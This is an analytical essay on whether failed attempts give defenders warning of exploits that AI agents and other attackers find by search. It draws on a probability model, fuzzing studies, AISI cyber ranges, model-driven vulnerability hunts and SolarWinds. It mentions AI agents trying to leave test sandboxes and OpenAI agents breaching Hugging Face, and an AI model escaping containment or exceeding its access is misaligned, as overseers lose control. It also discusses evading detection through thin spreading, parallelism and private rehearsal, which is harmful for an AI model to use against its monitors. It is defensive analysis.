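# Failed attempts as a warning of exploits found by search

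## What failed attempts reveal, and why search should leave more of them than insight

In computer security, a failed attempt is an unsuccessful try at getting past a system's protections, such as a wrong password, a refused connection, or a malformed file that crashes the program meant to read it. Defenders watch for these failures because an attacker who is still failing has usually not done the damage yet, and someone may still have time to step in.

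Failed attempts can warn that someone is searching for an exploit, but they give no warning when the first attempt succeeds. Suppose a burglar tries sixty stolen keys in a back door, one after another. The lock rattles, the dog barks, and a neighbour who looks out at the twentieth key can phone the police. A burglar who already has the right key opens the door on the first turn, without making any noise to alert the neighbour.

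The same contrast applies to software, and lately to AI systems that can look for software weaknesses on their own. If such a system gets past a barrier by trial and error, its owner may see a run of failures first, but if it does so by reasoning about how the barrier works, the owner may see nothing before the breach.

### The terms

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can use to break a system's rules. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in code, and includes those that an event may trigger by accident. An exploit is typically a program, a file or a sequence of commands that makes use of the weakness. A zero-day is a vulnerability that defenders don't yet know about, and NIST's glossary defines a *zero day attack* as any attack that exploits one.

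An attempt is one try at getting a system to do what its owner does not permit. Common definitions of "attack" are too narrow to use instead. Brooklyn College's *Information Security*, a set of teaching definitions, describes an attack as an action that harms a system, which excludes failed attempts. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, counts an attempt at unauthorized access as an attack but defines an attacker as a party with malicious intent. An AI system that tries to leave its test environment because its task seems to need the internet may have no malice, but its failed attempts are just as informative.

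Search means finding a working exploit by trying many candidates and keeping what works, with little understanding of why. Insight means understanding the target well enough to find an exploit in a few attempts.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run a command, read the result and choose the next command, often for hundreds of steps. A sandbox is a computing environment where a program can run without reaching anything outside it. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes test sandboxes that were isolated from both its own infrastructure and the public internet. Agents in these sandboxes could have tools such as a command line, the Python programming language, a web browser and a package installer.

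### From blind trial to full understanding

Search and insight are the two ends of a range. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon showed how wide that range is by imagining a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A burglar who tries the 100¹⁰ combinations blindly should expect to go through about half of them, or fifty billion billion, which would take some 1.6 billion years at a thousand tries a second. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, at about fifty tries each, for a total of about five hundred tries.

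The second burglar opens the safe without insight, by turning dials and listening for clicks. Roughly 490 of his five hundred settings are wrong, but the clicks let him finish in an afternoon a search that would otherwise be impossible. Simon concluded that human problem solving, even at its most insightful, consists of "varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity". Blind search almost never gets past anything well made, so the searches that succeed in practice tend to have some guidance, and they could leave anywhere from a handful of failures to many thousands.

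Simon also identified two sources of this selectivity. One is feedback, in which the solver tries a path, sees what happens and uses the result to choose the next. The other is previous experience with similar problems, which can reduce or eliminate trial and error. An attacker has to interact with the target to get feedback from it. For example, an error message may differ slightly when half the input is right, but the attacker has to trigger the error to see the difference. Drawing on previous experience requires no such interaction. Two attackers may therefore be equally selective, yet one may give defenders much less warning.

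Recent work on finding software flaws includes examples from most of the range between blind search and insight. Fuzzers, which run a piece of code on huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks, are at the blind end. A coverage-guided fuzzer does a little better because it keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and varies those, much as a safecracker keeps a dial setting that clicks. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described how Claude Opus 4.6 looked for flaws. They put the model in a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with copies of open source programs and standard analysis tools, and gave it no special instructions for using them.

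Claude first tried fuzzing OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, and then reading its code manually, but neither worked. It then used general experience of where programmers make mistakes to search for function calls that often cause trouble, and found a place where the program joined several pieces of text without checking that the result would fit. This is a buffer overflow, in which data runs past the memory set aside for it.

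Claude found a bug in GhostScript, which processes PostScript and PDF files, by doing something closer to testing a hypothesis. Fuzzing and manual analysis had failed again. Claude then read the code's change history, found an earlier security fix, and looked for other places that called the same function and might still lack the fix. It found one and confirmed its guess by building a file that crashed the program.

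Finding the bug in CGIF, a library for GIF images, depended mostly on insight, because it required understanding the compression algorithm. CGIF's code assumed that compressed data is always smaller than the original. But the algorithm keeps a table of recurring patterns and inserts an extra marker when an input fills that table, so the compressed data can end up larger than the original and overflow the space set aside for it. Carlini and colleagues point out that even a test suite that ran every line and every branch of the code could have missed the bug.

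The model's own developer picked these three cases from more than 500 validated flaws, and the account does not include the number of tries behind each. Still, in two of the three, a system capable of fairly sharp reasoning first tried several approaches that failed, so the elegance of a finished exploit is weak evidence about how many failures came before it. The programs' maintainers could not have noticed these failures, because all of them happened inside the researchers' virtual machine.

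Better understanding reduces the number of failures an attacker needs, but AI agents increase the number an attacker can sustain. David Mytton, chief executive of the security company Arcjet, argues in a column for SC Media that a human attacker cannot keep up thousands of failed actions for days, while an agent can. He writes that most of the more than 17,000 actions in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, achieved nothing. He gives no exact figure, and he sells security products, but his reasoning seems sound. Whether understanding or persistence has the larger effect on the number of failures will vary with the attacker and the target.

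### What a failure leaves behind

A trace is any record or side effect of an attempt. The most common place to find one is a log, the running record a machine or program keeps of what happened and when. A log entry is not necessarily a warning. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) uses "event" for any observable occurrence on a computing system, including ordinary logins, and "incident" for one that actually or imminently endangers the system or its data, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate the law or the rules of use. Most failed attempts are logged only as events, and someone has to work out that they are more than that.

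Traces come in roughly three kinds. The simplest is the failed probe, where the attacker asks for something and the system refuses. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an April 2026 paper, describes simulated networks in which AI agents attack and defend. The defending agent periodically checks logs and network traffic for signs such as failed logins and port scans (which try a machine's numbered entry points to see which ones answer). When it finds them, it can add a firewall rule, change passwords, cut off a machine or put out a decoy. It also starts with a complete map of the network and the administrator's credentials, because the paper assumes that defenders know their own systems while attackers have to discover them.

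An unusual query is harder to notice, because the system may accept it. For example, if someone enters four thousand letters in a surname field, the program may handle the input correctly. But no ordinary customer has a surname that long, so somebody may be testing for a buffer overflow.

Attackers also cause intermediate accidents, which are crashes and outages on the way to something else. The best-known example is Triton, malicious software that intruders used in August 2017 against the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical refinery. Such a system halts the process when conditions become dangerous, and the intruders were trying to reprogram its controllers. According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), the system detected that the new code was invalid and shut the process down safely, and the investigation uncovered the malware. Fortune (2017) reported that the security company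 FireEye believed the attackers had triggered the shutdown by mistake while probing the system to learn how it worked.

The warning from Triton came late. The intruders already controlled a workstation that ran the safety system, so the accident exposed only their final step. The warning was also expensive, because the plant was shut down for more than a week, according to MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques. But losing that production was much better than running a refinery without its safety system.

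NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, published in 2012 and since replaced by the 2025 document, divides the signs of an incident into precursors, which suggest that one may be coming, and indicators, which suggest that one may be happening or may already have happened. It states that most attacks have no precursor that the target can detect. Failures may still serve as a warning, because many of them seem to count as indicators, which the guide calls "all too common". It lists the log entries of a vulnerability scanner as a precursor, but repeated failed logins from an unfamiliar machine, and even an alert about an attempted buffer overflow, as indicators. Indicators are hard to use because an organisation may receive thousands or millions of alerts a day, many of them false, and a server can crash for reasons that have nothing to do with an attack.

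### Where someone could see it

The three vantage points that matter for observing attempts are the target, the company running the AI system, and a service between the two.

The target knows best what normal use looks like, but it sees only what reaches it, not what the same attacker tried against others. A cloud host or internet provider handles traffic for many targets, and NIST's 2025 guidance notes that such a provider may spot malicious activity sooner than any single customer because it can compare events across all of them. Firewalls and routers along the way usually log the connections they block, but the 2012 guide warns that these entries contain little about what the other side was trying to do.

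The company running the AI system can in principle see the most. It can record every command its agents issue, for any target, along with the results and often the model's written reasoning. It can also see attempts that fail inside the sandbox and never reach a target. But if an attacker downloads a model and runs it on private hardware, the developer sees nothing, and only the other two vantage points remain.

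### The argument in five premises

The case for treating failures as a warning runs as follows. Each premise has at least one known way of going wrong.

1. An attacker who searches needs many attempts. Rising skill could break this, by moving the attacker along the range towards insight.
2. Most of those attempts fail. Skill threatens this too, and so does a target so full of weaknesses that an early guess works.
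3. The failures leave traces where a defender can find them. Rehearsal could break this: the attacker makes the attempts on a copy or simulation that the defender cannot see, and brings only the finished exploit to the real target.
4. Someone sees the traces and recognises them as part of an attack. Thin spreading works against this, with a few attempts from each source, against each target or on each day. So does ordinary noise, the mass of innocent errors in which a few hostile ones disappear.
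5. There is time to act before the first harmful success. Parallel attempts could break this, because a thousand agents working at once can squeeze months of failures into an hour. A slow response could break it as well, however early the warning came.

A useful warning needs all five premises. If each held 80% of the time, independently, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The real premises are surely not independent (a skilled attacker is also more likely to rehearse), so this figure only illustrates how quickly the odds fall when a conclusion needs several reasonable-looking steps to hold.

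The first two premises mostly concern the attacker, while the last two depend largely on the defender and can fail even when there are many traces. OpenAI had a failed break-out attempt, an alert and an outage on record before its agents breached Hugging Face, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or did not act on several such signs.

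## Estimating how many failures come before a success, and how long they last

A small probability model can roughly estimate the quantities in three of the five premises. These premises are that an attacker who searches needs many attempts, that most of them fail, and that there is time to act before one works. The model's inputs are the chance that an attempt works, the chance that someone notices a failed attempt, and the rate of attempts.

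### Counting the failures

Let p be the success chance, the probability that a single attempt works, and suppose that p is the same for every attempt, whatever happened before. The attacker then needs 1/p attempts on average. The last attempt is the success, so the expected number of failures before it is 1/p − 1, or (1 − p)/p. An attacker with p = 0.001 should expect 999 failures, and one with p = 0.5 should expect one.

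The number of failures before a success varies widely around the average, which is 999 when p = 0.001. At that probability, about one attacker in ten succeeds within the first 105 attempts, and about one in ten is still failing after 2,300. A defender who plans for the average will sometimes see far fewer failures before a success.

Now let d be the notice chance, the probability that someone recognises a given failure as part of an attack. An attempt can succeed (probability p), fail and draw notice (probability (1 − p)d), or fail unnoticed, in which case the attacker simply tries again. Unnoticed failures don't affect who wins the race between success and notice, so the chance that success comes first is

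p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.001 and d = 0.01, the chance that the attacker gets in unnoticed is 0.001/0.01099, or about 9%. A defender who overlooks 99 of every 100 failures still gets a warning about nine times in ten, because the attacker usually fails many times before succeeding. With p = 0.5 and the same d, the attacker gets in unnoticed about 99% of the time.

The formula can also be written as 1/(1 + N), where N is the expected number of noticed failures before the success. N is about 10 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. In the first case, raising d to 0.1 cuts the chance of an unnoticed success to about 1%. Better detection helps much less in the second case, because the first attempt works half the time, which leaves even a defender who notices every failure without warning. In general, the chance of an unnoticed success can't fall below p.

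The weakest assumption is probably that each failure has an independent chance of being noticed. Failures from one attack tend to look alike, so a filter that discards the first will probably discard the rest. If there is a one in five chance that the relevant log is switched off, the chance that every failure goes unnoticed is at least one in five, however many there are. The model therefore overestimates the chance of detecting a long search.

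### Adding time

If the attacker runs m searches in parallel, each making r attempts per minute, the expected wait for a success is 1/(p m r) minutes. At p = 0.001 and one attempt per minute, a single search takes 1,000 minutes on average, or about 17 hours. With 100 searches in parallel, the average falls to 10 minutes. The expected number of failures is still 999 and the chance of an unnoticed success is still 9%, but the defender has about 10 minutes to respond instead of 17 hours.

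The formula treats attempts as a steady stream, but each attempt takes time to finish, and running attempts in parallel can't make the wait shorter than one attempt. If an attempt takes a minute and the attacker starts 1,000 together, there is a 63% chance that at least one works within that minute. The defender then sees the failures and the breach at the same time, too late for the failures to serve as a warning, so they are useful only to investigators.

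The defender needs lead time, the time between the first noticed failure and the first harmful success. When attempts are independent, a failure does not change how many more to expect before a success. The expected wait after the first noticed failure is therefore still 1/(p m r), the same as when the attacker started. In the 17-hour example with d = 0.01, the defender notices the first failure after an hour and a half on average, and the expected wait from that point is still 17 hours.

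d affects whether the defender gets a warning, but the lead time it gives depends only on p and the pace of attempts. With one attempt a minute, the success has about a 6% chance of coming within an hour of the first noticed failure. With 100 attempts running in parallel, the chance is over 99%. A ten-minute warning helps only if the response lag (the time it takes to stop further attempts) is shorter than ten minutes.

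### Searches in which failures bring the attacker closer

Independent trials are the best case for the defender, because the attacker gains nothing from a failure. When an attacker works through a finite list, each failure eliminates a candidate. If one of N candidates works, the expected number of failures is (N − 1)/2. After k failures, the expected number of attempts remaining is (N − k + 1)/2, so each unnoticed failure shortens the defender's lead time. If the list has 1,000 entries and the defender first notices something at the 900th failure, the expected number remaining is only about 50.

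An attacker who learns from failures does better still, because p rises with each one. Simon's burglar, who listens for a click at each dial of the defective safe, is an example. Suppose that p starts at 0.001 and each failure adds another 0.001. The attacker then needs only about 39 attempts on average, and one who has already failed 20 times should expect to need about 25 more.

The table compares the three searches at one attempt a minute, with d = 0.01. In all three, the first attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working.

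| Search | Expected failures | Chance of success before anyone notices | Expected lead time if someone does notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trials, p = 0.001 | 999 | 9% | 17 hours |
| Working through a list of 1,000 | about 500 | 10% | 7.6 hours |
| Learning, p rises by 0.001 per failure | 38 | 69% | 26 minutes |

If the attacker works through a list of candidates instead of making independent trials, the number of failures halves, but the chance of an unnoticed success barely changes. This is because most unnoticed successes happen early, before crossing off candidates makes much difference. Learning makes every measure worse for the defender. The learning rate here is invented, and real attackers probably learn in jumps, with long periods of no progress between them. But an attacker who learns quickly will generally leave fewer failures, and the last ones will come shortly before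 the breach.

### Guessing memory addresses

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, ran an experiment that fits the model unusually well. They tested address-space randomization, a defence that loads parts of a program at random places in memory so that an attacker has to guess where a piece of code sits. Their target was Apache, a widely used web server, running on a 32-bit computer, where the code could start at any of 65,536 positions. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the connection, and Apache replaced it with a new process that had the same memory layout, so the attacker could rule out that position and try the next. This is a search through a list, which takes 32,768 guesses on average and 65,536 at worst.

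In ten trials the attack took 216 seconds on average. The fastest trial took 29 seconds and the slowest 810. Apache's default settings allowed 150 processes to run at once, and Shacham and colleagues identify this as the limit on their speed. The average works out at roughly 150 guesses a second, or one per second for each process, so a single process guessing at that pace would have needed about nine hours. (A steady search of a list can't last more than about twice its expected time, so the 810-second trial suggests that the pace varied.)

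Under the model, a warning was almost certain. Even if an administrator had only a one in a thousand chance of noticing any given crash, the attack would have gone unnoticed less than 2% of the time. The first noticed crash would have come about seven seconds in, leaving about three and a half minutes to respond. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this was enough, because diagnosing the network traffic, looking up the flaw, judging how serious it was and taking corrective measures would take longer than the attack. The first four premises hold here about as well as a defender could hope, but the warning is still close to worthless because of the 150 parallel processes.

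Shacham and colleagues also considered a server that changes its memory layout after every crash. The attacker could no longer rule out failed guesses, so each guess would be an independent trial with p = 1/65,536, and the expected number of guesses would double to 65,536. They concluded that reshuffling is a weak defence because it can at most double the expected number of guesses. The gain can be larger for someone relying on a warning. If the first notice comes when the attacker has tried half the possibilities, the expected number of remaining guesses is about 16,000 with a fixed layout and about 65,000 with reshuffling.

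They make a similar point about automatic alarms. If an alarm goes off at ten crashes in a minute, an attacker can make nine guesses a minute without triggering it. This is correct, but the alarm can still be useful even if it never goes off. At nine guesses a minute, the expected 32,768 guesses take about two and a half days instead of under four minutes, and somebody may notice the attack by other means during that time.

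Defenders can also lower p by randomizing over more positions. Shacham and colleagues expected a 64-bit machine to have at least 40 bits available for randomization, which gives more than a trillion possible positions. At the speed of their test, searching them would take over a century. They thought an attack of that size was unlikely to go unnoticed.

In *On the Effectiveness of Address Space Randomization*, a Dailydave mailing list discussion of the paper, Brad objected that the 216 seconds depended on Apache allowing 150 simultaneous connections, and that other server programs don't behave this way. The setting was hardly contrived, since 150 was Apache's default, but Brad was right that the time is a poor guide to other software. The number of guesses depends on the randomization, so it would carry over to any server with the same 65,536 positions, but the time depends on how many guesses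 the server accepts at once.

A more important limit of the experiment is that the attacker already knew the flaw and was missing only a number from a known range. Shacham and colleagues had added the flaw themselves, modelling it on one in an Oracle module, because that version of Apache had no known flaw of the right kind. An attacker who still has to find a flaw doesn't know p, or even whether there is a flaw to find.

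### Harder targets and more machines

The best evidence for that sort of search comes from fuzzing with random inputs. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time that two popular coverage-guided fuzzers spent on nearly 300 open source programs. Finding each additional bug within a fixed time took exponentially more machines, so each new bug might require roughly doubling the number of machines.

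Their explanation starts from the same p as above, here the probability that a random input triggers a particular bug. The chance of finding that bug within n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A few bugs are common and a great many are very rare, so a fuzzer finds the common ones quickly and then takes longer and longer to find each new one.

An attacker's chance of success therefore depends partly on how much testing the defenders have already done. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's fuzzers, running on 25,000 machines, have stopped finding bugs, and that running them for a month on 2.5 million machines then finds five new critical ones. Once Google fixes those, an attacker who runs the same fuzzer for a month on 5 million machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another.

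Fixing vulnerabilities makes a warning more likely, at least when the attacker searches blindly, because each round of fixes lowers p for whatever is left. In the earlier example, halving p from 0.001 to 0.0005 doubles the expected failures to about 2,000 and cuts the chance of an unnoticed success from 9% to 5%. It also doubles the expected wait, but an attacker who can afford twice as many machines can cancel that delay without reducing the expected number of failures.

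Böhme and Falk's second result is that the time needed to find the same bugs is inversely proportional to the number of machines, so 512 machines would need under a minute to match what one machine did in 5 hours and 55 minutes. They calculated this figure by dividing the times in recorded fuzzing runs by 512, without running 512 machines. The calculation assumes that every machine instantly receives any useful input that another one finds. This assumption is harmless for independent trials, because the machines have nothing to share.

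In a preliminary test, Böhme and Falk found that sharing discoveries made a very large difference to how well parallel coverage-guided fuzzers, which learn as they search, scaled. When 32 of them did not share discoveries, the group scaled little better than 32 fuzzers that learned nothing. Parallel attackers, including AI agents that can tell each other what failed, probably get the full speed-up only to the extent that they share what they learn.

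### Is the success chance rising?

If p is rising as AI systems improve, the number of failures before a success should be falling. The most useful public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for attack exercises. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

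Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In tests published in April 2026, it succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10.

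Ten runs is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, the newer one would still have up to about a one in eight chance of finishing at least three more runs than the earlier one. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs on a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version could not complete, so the improvement is probably real.

A run is also a much bigger unit than an attempt, because it contains a long series of actions, many of which may fail even when the run succeeds. If all 32 steps were equally hard, which is unrealistic, raising the chance of getting past each step from about 96.3% to about 98.4% would double the rate of complete takeovers from 3 runs in 10 to 6 in 10.

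On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that reached the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

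All twelve runs succeeded, which suggests with 95% confidence that the chance of success per run is at least 78%. Because no run failed, any warning would have to come from failed actions inside a run, and the success rate doesn't measure how many of those there were.

The models that cracked AISI's hardened cyber range may well have failed many times first. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned across systems. This looks like the learning search in the table, in which p rises as failures accumulate. It was also slow by machine standards. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. An attacker who launches many runs in parallel can expect one to be fast, but can't shorten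 a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last. If some of the early experiments failed visibly, a defender might have had several hours of warning.

Models succeed less often in other tests. The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 offensive challenges on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Neither solved any in the hardest category. The chance of success appears to depend on the target at least as much as on the model.

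Repeating runs is cheap, which affects m. A full-length run on AISI's ranges, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The estimates for two models that anyone can download were $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hundred parallel runs would cost about $8,500 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $119 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got much less far into The Last Ones, so the cheapest attempts are also the most likely to fail. An attacker might accept more failures if nobody is watching for them.

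### What the missing defenders leave unknown

AISI's results give p under conditions where d hardly mattered. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alert. Zero Energy ran automated endpoint protection, software that watches individual machines for malicious activity, but had no human or AI security team to respond. It was also easier than AISI intended. The tested models had their safeguards against misuse disabled, some Windows protections were off, and an error in the network's configuration let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first.

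The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That may be fair for capability, since Help Net Security notes that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve the results. But the findings could easily overestimate success against a defended company, because a model that doesn't have to avoid alerts can try anything. Having to avoid them might lead it to make fewer and more careful attempts, which would lower d but also slow it down, and nobody has published how the two effects balance.

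Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expressed the same reservation. He said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not provide evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team". AISI's researchers, whom Mathur quotes, said an attacker would still have to "avoid or outpace" detection and any security team that is watching. An attacker would avoid detection by keeping d low, and outpace it by making the lead time shorter than the response lag. AISI says it will test models on ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which could begin to measure both.

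## Checking whether the failures can happen on a private copy instead

An attacker can also avoid detection by rehearsing on a private copy of the target. The attacker may fail just as often, but the crashes and error messages all happen on the attacker's own machine, where neither the target's owner nor any service in between can see them.

The earlier formula gives a rough idea of the effect. With p = 0.001 and d = 0.01, the attacker got in unnoticed about 9% of the time. If only one failure in ten happens on the live target, the defender can notice only those, so d is in effect 0.001 and the chance of an unnoticed success rises to 50%. If one failure in a hundred is live, it rises to 91%. These figures still understate the attacker's chance, because they assume the live failures are spread evenly through the search. An attacker who rehearses properly will leave the live attempts until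 the end, when each one already has a high chance of working.

### What the attacker would have to copy

Whether an attacker can rehearse against a given target depends on four things: its software, its configuration, its data and its defences.

The software is usually the easiest to get. Anyone can download open source code or buy most commercial programs. Commercial programs normally come without their source code, but the lack of source code is less of an obstacle than it used to be. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving the model programs without source code, having it reconstruct a plausible version of the source, and then asking it to look for flaws. Working entirely offline, they found vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Outsiders never receive any copy of a program that runs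 only on its owner's servers, although attackers can prepare some attacks on a hosted machine-learning model by practising on another model.

The configuration is the set of options that the target's owner has chosen. An attacker can reproduce the factory settings exactly but may have to guess at anything the owner has changed. The security company TrustedSec argues in *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode* that a flaw is worth much less to an attacker if it appears only in a configuration that almost nobody runs, or if it is on an internal network that the attacker can't reach.

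Data includes passwords, encryption keys, customer records and anything else particular to one installation. In the Apache experiment by Shacham and colleagues, a single missing number caused tens of thousands of live failures.

An attacker can copy part of a target's defences by buying the same security product and studying its rules, thresholds and exclusions. But TrustedSec describes the typical organisation as having about fifteen years of overlapping products, exceptions and half-finished deployments, with a rule enforced in one department and only logged in another. An attacker cannot buy a copy of that mix, or rehearse against the particular people who will be on duty.

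An attacker doesn't always need all four. If the flaw works with the default settings and requires no secret from the target, a copy of the software may be enough.

### Searching source code in private

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview reports in unusual detail how many tries such a search takes. Carlini and colleagues put each program and its source code in a sandbox and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to check them, and repeated this until it either produced a working demonstration or reported finding nothing. The researchers gave each copy of the model a different file to concentrate on so that many copies could work at once without finding the same bug. They started with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs.

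They made a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an outsider crash a machine over a network. The run that found it cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If only that one run found the 27-year-old flaw, each run had about a one in a thousand chance of finding it, as in the worked examples above. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, cost about $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw and several others.

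A larger internal test had similar results. The model made one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, where outside data enters a program, across about a thousand open source projects. It took full control of ten fully patched targets. More than 99.8% of the runs failed to achieve full control, even though the model did far better than its predecessors, which took full control of none.

These searches fit two of the five premises well, because the attacker needs many attempts and most of them fail. But they don't fit the premise that the failures leave traces where a defender can find them. A company running OpenBSD would have found no trace of those thousand runs, however good its logs were.

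Anthropic has an interest in its model looking capable, and outsiders could not check most of its claims at the time because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched. This matters less here because, if Anthropic exaggerated the model's success rate, the true number of private failures was even higher.

In an independent example from July 2026, Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find wp2shell, a chain of flaws in the website software WordPress that lets an anonymous visitor take over a site. His account, Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), describes how he set up the search. (RCE stands for remote code execution, or running one's own commands on someone else's machine.) Kues downloaded the latest stable version of WordPress and deleted its change history so that the model could not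 look there for hints. He allowed up to four agents at a time and told them to spend at least six hours before giving up. He also required a flaw that would work in a typical installation, because in his experience models sometimes "cheat" by assuming settings that no real site would have.

The agents had instructions to keep a register of their approaches, mark the ones that had stalled, and start a new round when a batch of ideas failed. If the agents followed these instructions, they kept a better record of their failures than most defenders ever get, but Kues held it rather than a defender. He doesn't say how many approaches failed.

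Kues was sceptical when the agents reported a way to read a site's database without logging in. He installed a standard WordPress site on a remote server and asked the model for the administrator's email address, which it produced within a couple of minutes. About four hours later, the model had found a way to get from reading the database to full control. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that the whole search took roughly ten hours and cost about $25.

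WordPress was close to an ideal target for rehearsing an attack on a private copy. Its code is free, the flaw worked in the standard configuration with no add-ons, and the attack needed no password or other secret. The owner of a live site might have had ten hours to notice strange requests if the agents had searched there, but would have had minutes at most against an attacker who arrived with the finished exploit.

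We can't tell from one success how often such searches work, and TrustedSec notes that another operator could point the same model at the same code and find nothing. But a low success rate shouldn't reassure the defender much, because operators who fail can run the search again in private for another $25.

OpenAI was probably the only outside party that could see the search, since Kues was using its hosted model, but it is less clear what OpenAI could have concluded from it. Kues meant to report the flaw and did, but a criminal could have used almost the same prompt, and Carlini and colleagues urge defenders to run such searches on their own software.

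Live attempts did appear once the flaw was public. WordPress released a fix on 17 July, copies of the exploit were circulating within hours, and Searchlight Cyber cites reports of mass exploitation on 19 July. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that the company's firewall for WordPress sites recorded attackers trying to trigger the flaw and, shortly afterwards, trying to get at the database. These records came from a firewall rule written for this flaw, which Wordfence gave its paying customers on 17 July. They showed who was attacking and how, but they gave no warning that the flaw existed.

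Searchlight Cyber's researchers used AI to help find several critical vulnerabilities in cPanel, a tool for managing websites. Attackers had already been exploiting one of them two months earlier. Those attackers must have made failed attempts somewhere, but either no defender could see the attempts or nobody understood them.

### What a copy leaves unsettled

An exploit that works on a copy may still fail on the real target. Carlini and colleagues expect that rebuilding the Linux kernel with different settings would break the Linux exploits they describe. Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, but for a test harness that lacked some of the real browser's protections. An attacker who had practised only on that harness would have had more to learn from live attempts or from a better copy.

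The FreeBSD exploit needed values that differ from one server to the next. Trying every possibility would have meant up to 4.3 billion guesses against the live machine, which even an inattentive administrator might notice. But Mythos Preview found that an ordinary request to some servers returns most of this information, which their designers probably regarded as harmless, so the attacker needs only a few guesses on the live machine.

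**SolarWinds.** Some attackers have no adequate copy to test on because they are attacking a process instead of a program. In 2019, intruders got into the systems of SolarWinds, a US company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. They wanted to hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in Orion so that SolarWinds itself would deliver it to customers. Their code had to survive the company's build process, in which computers turn source code into the finished product, and then pass unnoticed through digital signing and distribution. They could only be sure that it would by trying it on SolarWinds' real systems.

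According to Microsoft (2020), the evidence suggests that as early as October 2019 the attackers were testing whether they could insert code by adding harmless empty classes (containers for program code with nothing inside). SolarWinds shipped the modified version to its customers that month, Krebs on Security (2021) reported. The backdoor itself went into Orion releases from 20 February 2020, according to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*.

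A live trial had therefore been in a public product for at least sixteen weeks before the backdoor followed. Nobody used that lead time, because the trial didn't fail. An empty class causes no crash and triggers no alarm, so the only trace was a small difference between what SolarWinds' programmers had written and what the company released. Comparing the two might have exposed the trial, but few companies had any reason to do that in 2019. The intruders also took care to stay hidden. The tool they later used to insert the backdoor swapped the files only after the build was under way.

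Later signs were more visible but no easier to interpret. SolarWinds identified two customer support incidents that, in hindsight, may have been related to the backdoor. It investigated one with the customer and two outside security companies, but they didn't find the cause. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December 2020, almost ten months after the first backdoored release.

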